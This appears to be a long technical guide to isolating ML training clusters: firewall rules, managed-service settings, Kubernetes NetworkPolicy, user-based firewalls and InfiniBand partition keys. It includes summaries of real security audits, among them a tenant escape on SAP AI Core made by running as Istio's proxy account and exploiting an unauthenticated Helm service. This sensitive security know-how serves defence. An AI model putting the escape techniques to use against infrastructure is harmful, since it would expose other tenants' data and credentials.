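AWS offers EC2 Instance Connect Endpoint as a managed alternative to the gateway machine. The endpoint checks a user's AWS permissions. In an example from AWS's *Security groups for EC2 Instance Connect Endpoint*, the target machines accept SSH from the endpoint's security group. The company then has one less machine to patch, but a stolen AWS credential may be enough to open a connection.

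A VPN authenticates the user, and sometimes the device, at the start of a session. It then gives the user's laptop an address on the private network, which every program on the laptop can use. If the cluster admits the VPN's whole address range, 50 connected employees add 50 laptops that can submit work, even if some of those employees never train models. The dashboard also has to listen on a non-loopback address so that the laptops can reach it. The company can avoid both problems by limiting VPN users to the gateway and requiring SSH from there.

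An identity-checking proxy is a web server in front of the dashboard that makes people log in, usually with their company account, and passes on requests only from permitted users. It checks each request, so it can record who submitted each job. It can also let some people view the dashboard while blocking their requests to submit or delete jobs. This makes it the closest of these options to the per-user access controls that Ray lacks.

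The proxy's login protects only traffic that passes through the proxy, so the security group has to allow connections to port 8265 only from the proxy. Many web proxies cannot handle Ray Client's traffic because it does not use ordinary web pages. If a team solves this by opening Ray Client's port, 10001, directly, people can bypass the login.

### The rules for the example cluster

The example company chooses the SSH tunnel because its engineers already have SSH keys. The operator creates three security groups and deletes the old rule that admitted the office network. The head node belongs to both the cluster group and the head group, and AWS combines their rules.

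| Security group | Direction | Traffic | Other end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster (all 16 machines) | In | All | Cluster group | Training and Ray |
| Cluster (all 16 machines) | Out | All | Cluster group | Training and Ray |
| Head (head node only) | In | TCP 22 | Gateway group | Engineers' tunnels |
| Gateway | In | TCP 22 | Office address range | Login with a personal key |
| Gateway | Out | TCP 22 | Head group | Engineers' tunnels |

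AWS security groups are stateful, meaning they allow replies automatically, so the head node needs no outbound rule to answer the gateway. The cluster does need a few outbound rules for storage and downloads.

The change reduces the number of hosts that can submit work from 2,016 (the 16 cluster machines and 2,000 office hosts) to 17 (the cluster machines and the gateway). All 16 cluster machines can still submit work, even though the dashboard now listens only on the head node's loopback address, because they can reach the Ray agents on port 52365. The number of pairs of machines that can connect falls from 32,120 to 121, made up of 120 pairs within the cluster and the pair formed by the gateway and the head node.

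All 2,000 office hosts can still reach the gateway's SSH port, but the SSH server there checks credentials. An infected meeting-room screen that could previously run code on the cluster would now need an engineer's key. Counting the gateway as able to submit work is slightly cautious, because an intruder there would still need credentials for the head node. The intruder might find some if engineers store their keys on the gateway.

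The count also leaves out people who can change the rules. Anyone with permission to attach the cluster group to another machine can add an eighteenth host. The rules also don't separate the two teams, whose jobs can still reach each other on every port.

### What managed training services provide

A managed training service starts the machines for each job and removes them afterwards. Users submit jobs through the cloud provider's API, which checks their identity and permissions. This solves much of the original problem, because users no longer need an unauthenticated port to submit jobs. However, the training software inside the job still does not authenticate its callers, and most of the network protections are optional.

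| Service | Setting | Default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker | Customer's own VPC | Off | Mistakes in the customer's rules |
| Amazon SageMaker | Network isolation | Off | Traffic between the job's machines |
| Amazon SageMaker | Encryption between machines | Off | Code already running inside the job |
| Google Vertex AI | Private Service Connect interface | Off | Public access to the API |
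| Google Vertex AI | VPC Service Controls | Off | Access from sources on the allowlist |
| Azure Machine Learning | Managed virtual network | Off | Incoming access to the workspace |

By default, Amazon SageMaker runs jobs in a VPC that Amazon manages, and the containers can reach the internet. Customers can attach a job to their own VPC by listing subnets and security groups in the `VpcConfig` setting. AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Training Jobs Access to Resources in Your Amazon VPC* recommends private subnets without internet access and a security group that allows traffic between its members, as in the example cluster. Each machine needs at least two private addresses, or five with EFA, so a job on 16 machines with EFA needs 80.

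Network isolation is a separate setting, `EnableNetworkIsolation`. It limits a job's containers to traffic with one another and withholds AWS credentials from them, according to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026). SageMaker itself fetches the data and saves the model. An intruder who ran code in such a job would not find the kind of AWS credentials that the second ShadowRay group looked for. The setting can be combined with a customer's VPC, but the containers still cannot reach anything else in that VPC. Two of SageMaker's ready-made containers, including the one for reinforcement learning, do not support network isolation because they need direct access to storage.

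SageMaker can also encrypt the traffic between a job's machines. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* warns that this can make training slower and more expensive, especially for deep learning. If the job runs in a customer's VPC, the security group must allow UDP port 500 and the encryption protocol ESP between its members. Encryption protects the model's weights from someone listening on the network, but it does not stop malicious code already part of the job.

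Google now documents Vertex AI under the name Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Its API is reachable from the internet by default, although callers need permission to use it. According to Google Cloud, adding a private connection leaves the public route open. To close that route, the customer has to set up VPC Service Controls, which put a perimeter around chosen Google services and block outside requests unless the source is on an allowlist.

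The perimeter also changes where a job's internet traffic goes. Without it, a job attached to the customer's VPC still reaches the internet through Google's own gateways rather than through that VPC, according to Google Cloud's *Use Private Service Connect interface for Vertex AI Training*. The customer's firewall logs would show none of that traffic, so an empty log does not mean the job stayed offline. Google's sample request for such a job also turns on web access, which lets permitted users open a command line inside the training container. An operator who copies the sample should remove that line unless someone needs web access.

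Azure Machine Learning can create a managed virtual network for a workspace, where a team keeps its jobs, data and models. The network can allow all outgoing internet traffic or only traffic to approved destinations. Microsoft's *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation* states that this network controls only outgoing traffic. To restrict who can reach the workspace, the customer has to give it a private address, called a private endpoint, in a separate network of the customer's own.

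It is much easier to choose a network mode before the first job runs, because some of these choices are hard to reverse. A workspace that allows internet traffic cannot switch back to having no managed network, and one limited to approved destinations cannot switch back to allowing all internet traffic. To add a managed network to an existing workspace, the customer must first delete all of the workspace's computing resources.

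Even with a private endpoint, most management requests, such as those that create a job, go through Azure's general management service over public networks, according to Microsoft. These requests can include resource names and job settings, so customers should not put passwords in those settings. Customers also choose whether the training machines have public addresses, and Microsoft's *Secure an Azure Machine Learning training environment with virtual networks* lists going without them as cheaper and more secure.

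### Mistakes that reopen the boundary

A single change made for convenience can break a boundary that was set up correctly. The cluster's own rules may still look right afterwards, so the operator has to know where else to check.

A load balancer accepts connections and passes them to other machines. If someone puts one with a public address in front of the dashboard, strangers can reach the head node even though it has no public address itself. All of this traffic reaches the cluster's firewall from the load balancer's private address. On Kubernetes, a one-line change to a service's type can create a public load balancer. The clearest sign is an internet-facing load balancer in the cloud account's list that sends traffic to port 8265 or 10001. Another is a dashboard log in which every request comes from the same few private addresses.

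A dashboard bound to 0.0.0.0 listens for connections from other machines. If engineers can open the dashboard without starting a tunnel, it is listening beyond loopback and some rule is admitting them. With the rules above, this setting alone would expose the dashboard only to the other 15 members, which can already run code on the cluster, but it becomes dangerous when combined with another mistake. Developers' computers need the same check because they often have no cloud firewall to keep out the rest of the office or home network.

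Temporary access rules can stay in place after testing ends. AWS's EFA tutorial opens SSH to every IPv4 address and warns that the security group is for testing only, but later has the reader launch the finished cluster with that group. SSH at least checks credentials, but a similar rule for port 8265 would let in anyone who could reach the machine. The operator should look for rules whose source is `0.0.0.0/0` or its IPv6 equivalent, `::/0`, and for rules without a named owner or an end date.

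A Google Cloud allow rule with no listed source admits traffic from every address by default. NVIDIA's sample rule, which opens 1,018 ports for NCCL, SSH and a few other uses, lists no source, and neither do Google's own sample rules for Private Service Connect. If the machines have no public addresses, such a rule does not expose them to the internet, but it still admits traffic from every network linked to theirs. In the example, that would let all 2,000 office hosts back in. The operator can fix NVIDIA's sample by setting the cluster's own tag as the source.

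Another team may peer its VPC with the cluster's to copy a dataset, then leave the link in place without recording it. The link does no harm while the security group admits only its own members and the gateway. But a later rule for a broad private range such as 10.0.0.0/8, meant to admit one office, may also admit the forgotten network. The signs are a route to an address range that nobody recognizes, and connections in the traffic logs from addresses outside the cluster and its gateway.

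## Separating jobs that share a cluster

The security groups keep the office network out of the example cluster but don't separate its two teams, because no rule blocks connections between group members. Any engineer on one team can run code in the other team's jobs. So can an intruder who takes over a job, for example through a malicious package it installs. The teams can also interfere with each other by accident, because PyTorch's store uses the same default port for every job. A worker that starts with the wrong address can connect to the other team's store and disrupt its run.

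### Why each team needs its own Ray cluster

Ray's developers advise running separate Ray clusters for workloads that must be isolated from each other. One Ray cluster can schedule many jobs, but Ray is not designed to isolate them. The jobs share a head node and a control store, and Ray can put tasks from different teams on the same machine. A firewall cannot separate these jobs because it can filter only the traffic between Ray's processes, which looks the same whichever team's task caused it. Ray's developers expect application developers to decide which jobs need separating and platform operators to provide the separation.

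The example company therefore splits its cluster into two Ray clusters of eight machines, each with its own head node. Both head nodes still accept connections from all 16 machines, so the teams are not yet isolated. If each team always used the same eight machines, the operator could replace the cluster's security group with two groups, each of which accepts connections only from its own members. That is the simplest solution, but whenever one team has no work, its 64 GPUs sit idle.

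Many companies avoid this waste by letting Kubernetes place jobs on whichever machines are free. A security group attached to a machine does not follow a job that moves to another machine. A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy specifies which pods may exchange traffic and applies wherever those pods run.

Google Cloud says separating Ray clusters inside one Kubernetes cluster is not "hard" multitenancy. It considers this separation sufficient only for trusted code and for teams that trust each other with their data, and otherwise suggests separate Kubernetes clusters. Teams at the same company will often meet that condition, but customers of a cloud provider will not, because they have no reason to trust each other's code.

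### How NetworkPolicy works

Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, which are named groups of pods and other objects. A company can give each team its own namespace. A NetworkPolicy belongs to a namespace and selects pods in it by their labels. It can cover incoming connections (ingress), outgoing connections (egress) or both.

A pod that no policy selects accepts connections from anywhere, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. Once any policy selects the pod for ingress, it accepts only the connections that some policy allows, plus any from the machine it runs on. Isolation therefore depends on every pod having a policy. A new namespace starts with no policies, so its pods are open until somebody adds one.

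Policies can only allow traffic, so no policy can block what another allows. If one policy admits the monitoring system and another admits pods from the same job, a pod covered by both accepts traffic from either source. Suppose an engineer on team A cannot connect to a pod and adds a policy that allows all incoming traffic to the namespace. Every pod in the namespace is then open again, although the restrictive policies still appear in the list. When reviewing a namespace, the operator should look for an ingress rule written as `- {}`, which allows all incoming traffic.

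A connection between two pods has to pass the sender's egress rules and the receiver's ingress rules. Restricting incoming traffic on both sides is therefore enough to separate the two teams.

Kubernetes relies on the network plugin, which connects the pods, to enforce each NetworkPolicy. It accepts and stores a policy even when the plugin doesn't support the feature, in which case the policy has no effect. Correct policies are therefore not evidence of isolation until someone has tried a forbidden connection and seen it fail.

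A network plugin needs a moment to process a new policy, and a pod that starts in the meantime may run unprotected. Kubernetes cannot report when the plugin has finished. Whether a new policy closes connections that are already open also depends on the plugin, so an operator who adds policies to a busy cluster should restart the running jobs afterward.

An extra hyphen can also make a rule admit pods it was meant to exclude. A rule that lists a namespace and a pod label as one entry admits only pods that match both. Putting a hyphen before each makes them separate entries, so a pod that matches either is admitted. A rule meant to admit only the metrics collector in the monitoring namespace would then admit every pod in that namespace. Running `kubectl describe` shows how Kubernetes has interpreted the rule.

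The standard NetworkPolicy cannot set a default for all namespaces, include a rule that denies traffic, or log blocked connections. Some plugins add these functions. Calico has cluster-wide policies with priorities and explicit deny and log actions, according to Tigera, which maintains it. Mitchell (2026), in *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*, reports that Google's managed Kubernetes service now offers cluster-wide policies in preview, from version 1.36. With a cluster-wide deny rule that takes priority, an administrator can keep two teams apart even if one opens its namespace by mistake.

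### A policy for the example cluster

Suppose each team runs one training job of eight pods. Each pod occupies a whole machine and uses its eight GPUs. The teams' namespaces are called `team-a` and `team-b`. The operator applies these two policies to the first:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-ingress
  namespace: team-a
spec:
  podSelector: {}
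  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: same-job-only
  namespace: team-a
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      job: train-a
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          job: train-a
```

The empty selector in the first policy matches every pod in the namespace. Because the policy lists no permitted sources, those pods stop accepting connections from other machines. The second policy lets pods with the same job label connect to each other. It lists no ports, so they can connect on every port, as Ray and NCCL require. The operator then applies both policies to `team-b`, with its own job label.

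A pod selector without a namespace selector matches only pods in the policy's own namespace. Team B therefore cannot reach team A's pods by copying their label, unless it can create pods in `team-a`. Anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can choose its labels, so the job label prevents accidental connections between a team's own jobs but not deliberate ones by a team member.

Policies treat each direction of a connection separately, so the cluster's 16 machines have 16 × 15 = 240 directions between them. After the split, each machine accepts connections from only the seven others in its job, which leaves 2 × 8 × 7 = 112. The split removes the 128 directions between the teams, none of which training needed. An intruder in one job can now reach seven other machines instead of 15. Smaller jobs would reduce the number of allowed directions further, to 48 with four jobs of four machines.

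These policies do not restrict outgoing traffic. A default-deny egress policy would also block DNS, so the pods could no longer look up each other's names. If engineers submit work from a pod outside the job, the operator has to add a rule allowing that pod to reach port 8265.

### Pods on the host's network

A pod normally has its own network address, but a pod configured with `hostNetwork: true` uses the machine's address and network interfaces directly. Teams often use this setting for GPU training because it gives the pod access to the interfaces for RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets a network card read and write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor.

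NetworkPolicy largely does not apply to pods that use host networking. Kubernetes does not define how policies should affect these pods, and most plugins ignore policies that select them because they cannot distinguish the pods' traffic from the machine's own. Red Hat's *Network security* states that the rules do not affect pods with host networking. The table shows the effect on a connection from team B to team A when both teams have the policies above and the plugin behaves as most do.

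| Team B connects from | Team A's pod uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary pod on any machine | Its own address | Blocked |
| A host-network pod on another machine | Its own address | Blocked |
| A host-network pod on the same machine | Its own address | Allowed |
| Any pod | The host's network | Allowed |

If both training jobs use the host's network, all 240 directions stay open, but the list of policies looks the same as it would on a well-separated cluster. The operator should search the pod configurations for `hostNetwork: true` before relying on any policy.

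Some platforms make host networking unnecessary. In a configuration for one of Google's GPU networking systems, NVIDIA attaches the machine's GPU network interfaces to the pod individually and sets `hostNetwork` to false. If a job needs the host's network, the operator can use a plugin that also filters the machine's own traffic. Cilium's *Host Policies* describes rules that cover the host and its host-network pods, and Calico can apply policies to host interfaces. Such rules apply to everything on the machine, including SSH, so a mistake can lock the operator out. They also treat all host-network pods on a machine alike, so each machine should run only one team's jobs at a time.

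Even for ordinary pods, a NetworkPolicy does not stop InfiniBand's own traffic, which does not use IP. Kubernetes guarantees filtering only for TCP, UDP and SCTP, which all run over IP.

### Tools that create the policies automatically

Writing two policies for each job by hand works for two jobs but not for 50 a day. Several platforms now generate them.

Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 applies what the company calls a controlled network environment to every Ray cluster users create. The platform adds NetworkPolicies that limit traffic to the Ray cluster itself and block other pods. It also requires mutual TLS inside the cluster and a login for the dashboard. An earlier, much narrower Red Hat design protected only the web endpoints on the head node and admitted every pod in the same namespace, which would have left the dashboard agents on the other machines open. The main advantage of the newer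 version is that the platform enforces it, so teams cannot forget to request it.

Red Hat said it was contributing this work to KubeRay, the open-source software that creates and manages Ray clusters on Kubernetes. KubeRay has supported NetworkPolicy since version 1.7, according to Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.6 and v1.7* (2026). The feature is in alpha and off by default, so the operator first has to enable the `RayClusterNetworkPolicy` setting. Each Ray cluster's configuration can then block incoming traffic, outgoing traffic or both. KubeRay always allows the pods of one Ray cluster to reach each other on every port, and removes the policies when the cluster is deleted.

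Ray's developers warn that a pod can start before its KubeRay policy takes effect and briefly accept all traffic. The namespace-wide default-deny policy shown above closes that gap if the operator applies it first. It should block traffic only in the directions that the chosen KubeRay mode blocks. If the mode leaves outgoing traffic unrestricted but the namespace policy denies it, the pods lose their outgoing connections without an error message.

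Blocking both directions takes more work, because the operator has to add a rule for DNS. Without it, the workers cannot find the head node and the Ray cluster does not start. If Ray adjusts the number of workers automatically, the head node also has to reach the Kubernetes API server. The correct rule for that connection depends on the network plugin. Tests by KubeRay's developers found that the rule must use the address of the Kubernetes service with Amazon's plugin, but the address behind that service with Calico and Cilium. Using the wrong address blocks the connection. A policy that works on one cluster can therefore fail on another, even if both run the same version of Kubernetes.

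Jobs submitted to an existing Ray cluster need an exception too. Ray's documentation suggests a rule that admits pods with the label `ray.io/allow-head-access: "true"` to port 8265. Anyone who can create pods in the namespace can add that label, so the rule does not replace a login. The sample configuration uses `networkIsolation` for the setting that the rest of the guide calls `networkPolicy`. An operator who adapts the sample should correct the name, then run `kubectl get networkpolicy` to confirm that the policies exist.

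Volcano, a batch scheduler for Kubernetes, offers something similar for jobs that do not use Ray. Its `svc` plugin gives a job's pods stable names so they can find each other, and by default creates a NetworkPolicy for the job. Volcano's user guide shows that the policy admits incoming connections on any port, but only from pods with the same job name and namespace labels, and does not restrict outgoing traffic. A job that does not use the `svc` plugin gets no policy, and a user can switch the policy off with `--disable-network-policy=true`. The operator can search job files for that option, as it can for `hostNetwork: true`.

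### A firewall that checks who owns each end

Many training clusters use Slurm instead of Kubernetes. Slurm runs each job as ordinary Linux processes under the submitter's account, so there are no pods to label. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing center uses those accounts to separate its users. Its user-based firewall, described in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024), admits a connection only if the same user owns the processes at both ends.

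The Linux firewall on the receiving machine holds each new connection request and passes it to a small program. The program queries the sending machine for the user who owns the connecting process, and looks up the owner of the listening process locally. If the same user owns both, the firewall allows the connection. It checks only new connections, so it adds no delay to later traffic, which suits long training jobs.

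The firewall also admits a connection if the connecting user belongs to the primary group of the listening process. A user can therefore choose to share a program with others on the same project by starting it under an approved project group.

Prout and colleagues chose this design because researchers constantly write new programs, and a firewall based on ports cannot identify the purpose of an unfamiliar program's traffic. The same argument applies to Ray and PyTorch, which use many random ports. The firewall also prevents accidental connections between two users' programs that use the same port, such as PyTorch's default.

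A firewall that identifies the connecting user comes closer to replacing authentication than any rule based on addresses. But the receiving machine relies on the sending machine to identify that user, so an intruder with root access on the sending machine could supply a false identity. If both teams run their jobs under one shared service account, the firewall can't distinguish their connections and admits them all. An intruder who steals an engineer's account can reach all of that engineer's jobs.

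The firewall handles only TCP and UDP. It still controls most RDMA traffic indirectly, because most programs set up their RDMA connections over TCP. A program that uses InfiniBand's own connection manager bypasses the firewall.

Lincoln Laboratory combines the firewall with a rule that each machine runs jobs for only one user at a time. Users can log in by SSH only to machines where they have a job running. The laboratory also clears the GPUs after each job, because they otherwise keep the previous user's data in memory. An operator who lets Kubernetes move jobs between teams needs a similar step, since no network rule prevents a job from reading data that the previous job left on the same machine.

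### What an audit of GPU clouds found

Companies that rent GPUs to many customers need stronger separation between those customers than a single company needs between two of its teams, and some do not have it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tested these providers from April to July 2026 for its ClusterMAX ratings. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the security results. "Neoclouds" are cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs.

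The testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. They worked mostly from a customer's position, comparing software versions with public security bulletins and checking how the provider had configured the system, and they also interviewed providers and customers. They used only vulnerabilities that were already public, some more than three years old. They gave each provider 90 days to fix its problems before publication, and every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify one.

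The published findings are individual cases, some of them severe, and most do not name the provider. They show that some commercial providers had serious faults in 2026, but they do not give a rate, and a handful of cases is not enough to support the "most" in the title.

One provider used vCluster, open-source software that gives each customer what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. The customers shared one underlying cluster, including parts of its control plane, the central services that decide what runs where. While logged in to their own account, the testers could see other customers' namespace names and details of the physical machines. All the software was at least two years out of date. The cluster did not correctly enforce a default-deny NetworkPolicy. Every machine exposed its kubelet, the Kubernetes agent that starts containers, at a public internet address.

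Together, these faults gave the testers three possible ways to steal another customer's credentials and run code in its containers. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it between two accounts they controlled. One real customer on the same cluster serves language models to the public, so an attacker could have read its users' prompts or changed the model's answers. The provider fixed the problem after a few months and several reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its documentation.

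A working default-deny policy would have blocked direct connections between the customers' ordinary pods, but it could not have protected the kubelet, which runs on the machine, not in a pod. The example cluster protects its kubelets with private addresses and a security group, so outsiders could not reach them even if its NetworkPolicies failed.

vCluster's developers responded in September. In vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), they write that the provider had chosen "Shared Nodes," a mode meant for teams within one company, against their explicit advice. That mode separates the customers' control planes but not their workloads or their network traffic. For customers who do not trust each other, they recommend "Private Nodes," which gives each customer its own machines, together with a separate virtual network for each.

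vCluster has a commercial interest in this advice, but SemiAnalysis gives the same recommendation in its own rating criteria. The dates also make the provider's choice easier to understand. Private Nodes became generally available in August 2025, and software that was two years out of date in mid-2026 would have been older than that. The installed version probably did not offer the safer mode at all. Keeping the software current was therefore part of keeping the customers apart.

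At another provider, the testers' monitoring dashboard at first showed a different customer's machine next to their own. The provider corrected the display, but Nanos and colleagues found that the dashboard's credential still gave access to every customer's logs and measurements. Those customers included banks, telecom companies and a national intelligence agency. A NetworkPolicy does not help here, because every customer's dashboard legitimately connects to the same monitoring database. The database has to check which customer is making each request.

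The audit also found customers exposed to each other through programmable network cards, misconfigured InfiniBand keys and containers that failed to isolate the code inside them.

### Escaping the restrictions on SAP AI Core

Researchers at the security company Wiz had found a similar weakness two years earlier in a service built for training. SAP AI Core lets customers of the software company SAP train and run models on machines that SAP manages. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, the researchers signed up as ordinary customers and submitted a training job, which SAP ran in a Kubernetes pod. They could run their own code without exploiting a vulnerability because the service is meant to run customers' code.

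SAP had restricted the pod's network access with Istio, which runs a small proxy next to each application and sends the application's traffic through it. The proxy's own traffic has to be exempt, or it would loop back to the proxy, and Istio identifies that traffic by the user account the proxy runs under. SAP stopped customers from running their containers as root but let them choose any other account. The researchers chose the proxy's account, so the restrictions no longer applied to their traffic.

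The researchers could now reach an internal network where several services gave access to anyone who connected. Six file shares held training data and code, sorted by customer. An old version of Helm, a tool that installs software on Kubernetes, accepted commands without a login. The researchers used it to gain full administrator rights over the cluster, which let them read customers' passwords and cloud access keys in plain text. They could also have altered the software images that SAP used for the service.

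SAP enforced its network restriction inside the customer's own pod, where the customer's code could interfere with it. A network plugin usually enforces NetworkPolicy on the host machine, outside the pod, so changing the account inside an ordinary pod would not have removed the restriction. An operator who relies on a proxy to separate jobs should also add NetworkPolicies and prevent users from running jobs under the proxy's account.

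Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw on February 16. Twelve days later, the researchers bypassed that fix using two new flaws, and SAP had corrected everything by May 15. Wiz said no customer data was compromised. The researchers concluded that logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. The example company's inventory of open services should therefore also include the file storage, monitoring and installation tools that the training jobs can reach.

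## Isolating the fast network between GPUs

The NetworkPolicies that separate the example company's two teams do not cover the GPU fabric, which usually carries the gradients. Suppose the company moves its 16 machines to a provider that connects them with InfiniBand. Even if the operator recreates every firewall rule and NetworkPolicy, the two teams' machines can still exchange data over the fabric until someone divides it too.

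### Why firewalls cannot see RDMA

GPU fabrics get much of their speed from remote direct memory access (RDMA). A program first registers a block of memory with its network card, which creates a remote key (R_Key) for that block. The program sends the key and the block's address to a program on another machine. From then on, that machine's network card can read or write the block directly. The first machine's card checks the R_Key and completes each transfer without involving its own machine's processor or operating system kernel. The block can be in GPU memory, so GPUs can exchange gradients this way.

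*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) gives delays of microseconds and speeds above 100 gigabits per second. At 100 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy the 4 GB of weights in a one-billion-parameter model in about a third of a second.

The Linux firewall can block or log only packets that the kernel handles, and RDMA packets bypass the kernel. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that bypassing the operating system also bypasses all of its access controls. Most network plugins enforce NetworkPolicy in the kernel, so they miss RDMA traffic too. The socket listing from the inventory also omits RDMA connections, but `rdma resource show qp` lists them. A firewall can still stop programs from setting up RDMA connections over TCP, but it cannot stop an intruder from setting them up over the fabric itself.

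### What memory keys protect

Anyone with a valid R_Key and the matching address can read or write the memory without further authentication, according to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025). A leaked key could therefore let one tenant copy or corrupt another's data, and the victim's software would not detect it.

Attackers may not need a leak to learn the key and the address. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) argues that they can guess both, especially in storage systems that register a few large blocks of memory. The paper left building real attacks to future work, but *RoCE BALBOA* cites later studies that took over existing RDMA connections and found it simple.

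NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide describes a further check against guessed keys. The card ties each R_Key to a set of connections, called a protection domain, and drops any message that uses the key outside that set. The check is built into the chip, so even someone with root access to the machine cannot turn it off. An attacker who guesses a key must also forge packets on the victim's connection or hold a connection in the same domain. Programs that share one protection domain among several users lose much of this benefit.

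The keys that identify connections have a separate weakness. *NeVerMore* (2022) found that Linux's RDMA connection manager generated them from a weak source of randomness, so two connections opened together often had keys that differed by a single bit. An attacker who could log in to a machine could open connections there, work out other users' keys from them and forge requests to disconnect those users. The attack worked even with encryption between the machines. One forged disconnection could stop a 128-GPU training job, because an all-reduce needs every GPU.

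Memory keys limit what connected machines can do to each other, but they were designed for clusters whose users trust one another. To separate tenants, the operator has to prevent their machines from exchanging any traffic.

### How InfiniBand partitions work

Software called the subnet manager configures an InfiniBand fabric. It discovers the machines and switches, assigns their addresses and routes, and writes a table of partition keys (P_Keys) to every port. A machine cannot choose its own partitions. Each data packet carries a P_Key, and the receiving card drops the packet if the key does not match its table. Switches can make the same check at the port where each machine connects, so the check still works if an intruder tampers with the machine's card.

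A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 identify the partition, and the top bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. Two ports can communicate if they belong to the same partition and at least one is a full member. Limited members can therefore reach full members but not each other.

Every fabric has a default partition, number 0x7fff, which the subnet manager uses to reach the machines. A full member's key is the same number with the top bit set, 0xffff, which is easy to confuse with a limited member's key, 0x7fff.

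Suppose the operator puts team A in partition 0x0001 and team B in 0x0002. Each of the 16 machines is a full member of its team's partition and a limited member of the default partition. The table shows which keys match.

| One port's key | Other port's key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0x8001 (team A, full) | 0x8001 (team A, full) | Allowed |
| 0x8001 (team A, full) | 0x8002 (team B, full) | Blocked: different partitions |
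| 0x7fff (default, limited) | 0xffff (subnet manager, full) | Allowed |
| 0x7fff (default, limited) | 0x7fff (default, limited) | Blocked: both limited |
| 0xffff (default, full) | 0xffff (default, full) | Allowed |

With the correct settings, machines can exchange data only within their own team, which allows 56 of the 120 pairs. If the machines are full members of the default partition, as in the last row, all 120 pairs can exchange data, so the team partitions don't isolate the teams.

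Giving every port full membership in the default partition is an easy mistake to make because it is a common default. NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which runs the subnet manager on many commercial fabrics, does this unless the operator changes the setting. OpenSM, the open-source subnet manager, gives ports limited membership if its partition file exists but has no rule for the default partition. If OpenSM cannot find or read the file, it makes every port a full member, which can let every tenant on the fabric communicate with the others.

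Shared storage can cause the same problem. Oracle's *Implementing InfiniBand Partitioning across OVM RAC Clusters* describes database clusters that had separate partitions but shared one for storage. They were all full members of the storage partition, so machines in different clusters could reach each other through it. In October 2016, Oracle introduced limited membership for the database machines. They could still reach the storage servers, which were full members, but could no longer reach each other through the storage partition.

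### The keys that protect the fabric's settings

Partitions are only as secure as the tables that define them. InfiniBand uses several other keys to control who may read or change the fabric's settings.

| Key | What it guards | What the operator should set |
|---|---|---|
| M_Key | Each port's settings, including its partition table | A different random key per port, at protection level 2 |
| SA_Key | Sensitive changes to the fabric's directory, such as deleting records | A random key, with the enhanced trust model on |
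| VS_Key | NVIDIA's own diagnostic commands, used by tools such as `ibdiagnet` | A key per port |
| SM_Key | Handover from one subnet manager to another | A random key, with a list of permitted managers |

The M_Key matters most because, without it, a tenant with root access might send management packets that rewrite another port's partition table. At protection level 1, a sender needs the key to change settings but not to read them. At level 2, according to NVIDIA's UFM manual, reading requires the key too. A port can drop its protection if the subnet manager doesn't respond to a report of a wrong key within a set period, 60 seconds by default. This lets a replacement manager take over, but it also means the company should run a standby manager.

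The SA_Key protects the subnet administrator, a directory that answers queries about the fabric. The directory treats requests without the key as untrusted but still answers many of them. The enhanced trust model, which is off by default, limits untrusted requests to the few types a training job needs, such as looking up a path between two named machines.

These keys are access tokens and do not encrypt anything, according to NVIDIA's security guide. A 2026 NVIDIA announcement nevertheless describes tenants on a shared fabric as "cryptographically and logically separated." Partitions provide only the logical separation, so someone who can tap a cable or switch can read the traffic.

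NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* gives settings for a fabric with several tenants. The most important ones, from two configuration files, are:

```text
# gv.cfg
default_membership = limited
m_key_per_port = true
randomize_sa_key = true

# opensm.conf
m_key_protection_level 2
vs_key_enable 2
sa_enhanced_trust_model TRUE
```

The UFM server needs its own protection because anyone who controls it can change every partition. Its default administrator password is 123456, and the access token in the runbook's example lasts ten years. The server should be in the management zone, where tenants cannot reach it over the ordinary network.

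If tenants have root access to whole machines, NVIDIA also recommends blocking management packets on every machine that does not run a subnet manager. The operator does this by setting `SM_DISABLE=1` on the network card. A tenant with root could reverse the setting, so the operator should also enable NVIDIA's Secure Host feature, which prevents the machine from changing it.

NVIDIA has since added profiles to UFM that apply many of these settings at once. The name of the "Bare Metal Cloud" profile may mislead providers, because according to NVIDIA that profile sets up partitions, but only "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" fully protects the management keys. UFM can also produce a security report that lists incorrect settings.

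### Two fabrics that exposed other customers

Nanos and colleagues audited GPU clouds and found two providers with badly configured InfiniBand fabrics. They used only standard diagnostic tools, and one provider had already installed them on the login machine.

The first provider had given the testers' cluster its own partition key, 0xa601, but had left the default key, 0xffff, active. When the testers ran `saquery`, which queries the fabric's directory, it listed 532 hostnames and endpoints, including names that identified other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key.

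If the provider used OpenSM or software based on it, the result is consistent with OpenSM's source code. The directory returns a record only if the port described in it shares a partition with the requesting port. Since 0xffff is the full-member key for the default partition, the testers' machine shared a partition with every port on the fabric, and the directory was working as designed. The same membership probably also allowed the testers' machines to exchange data with other customers' machines.

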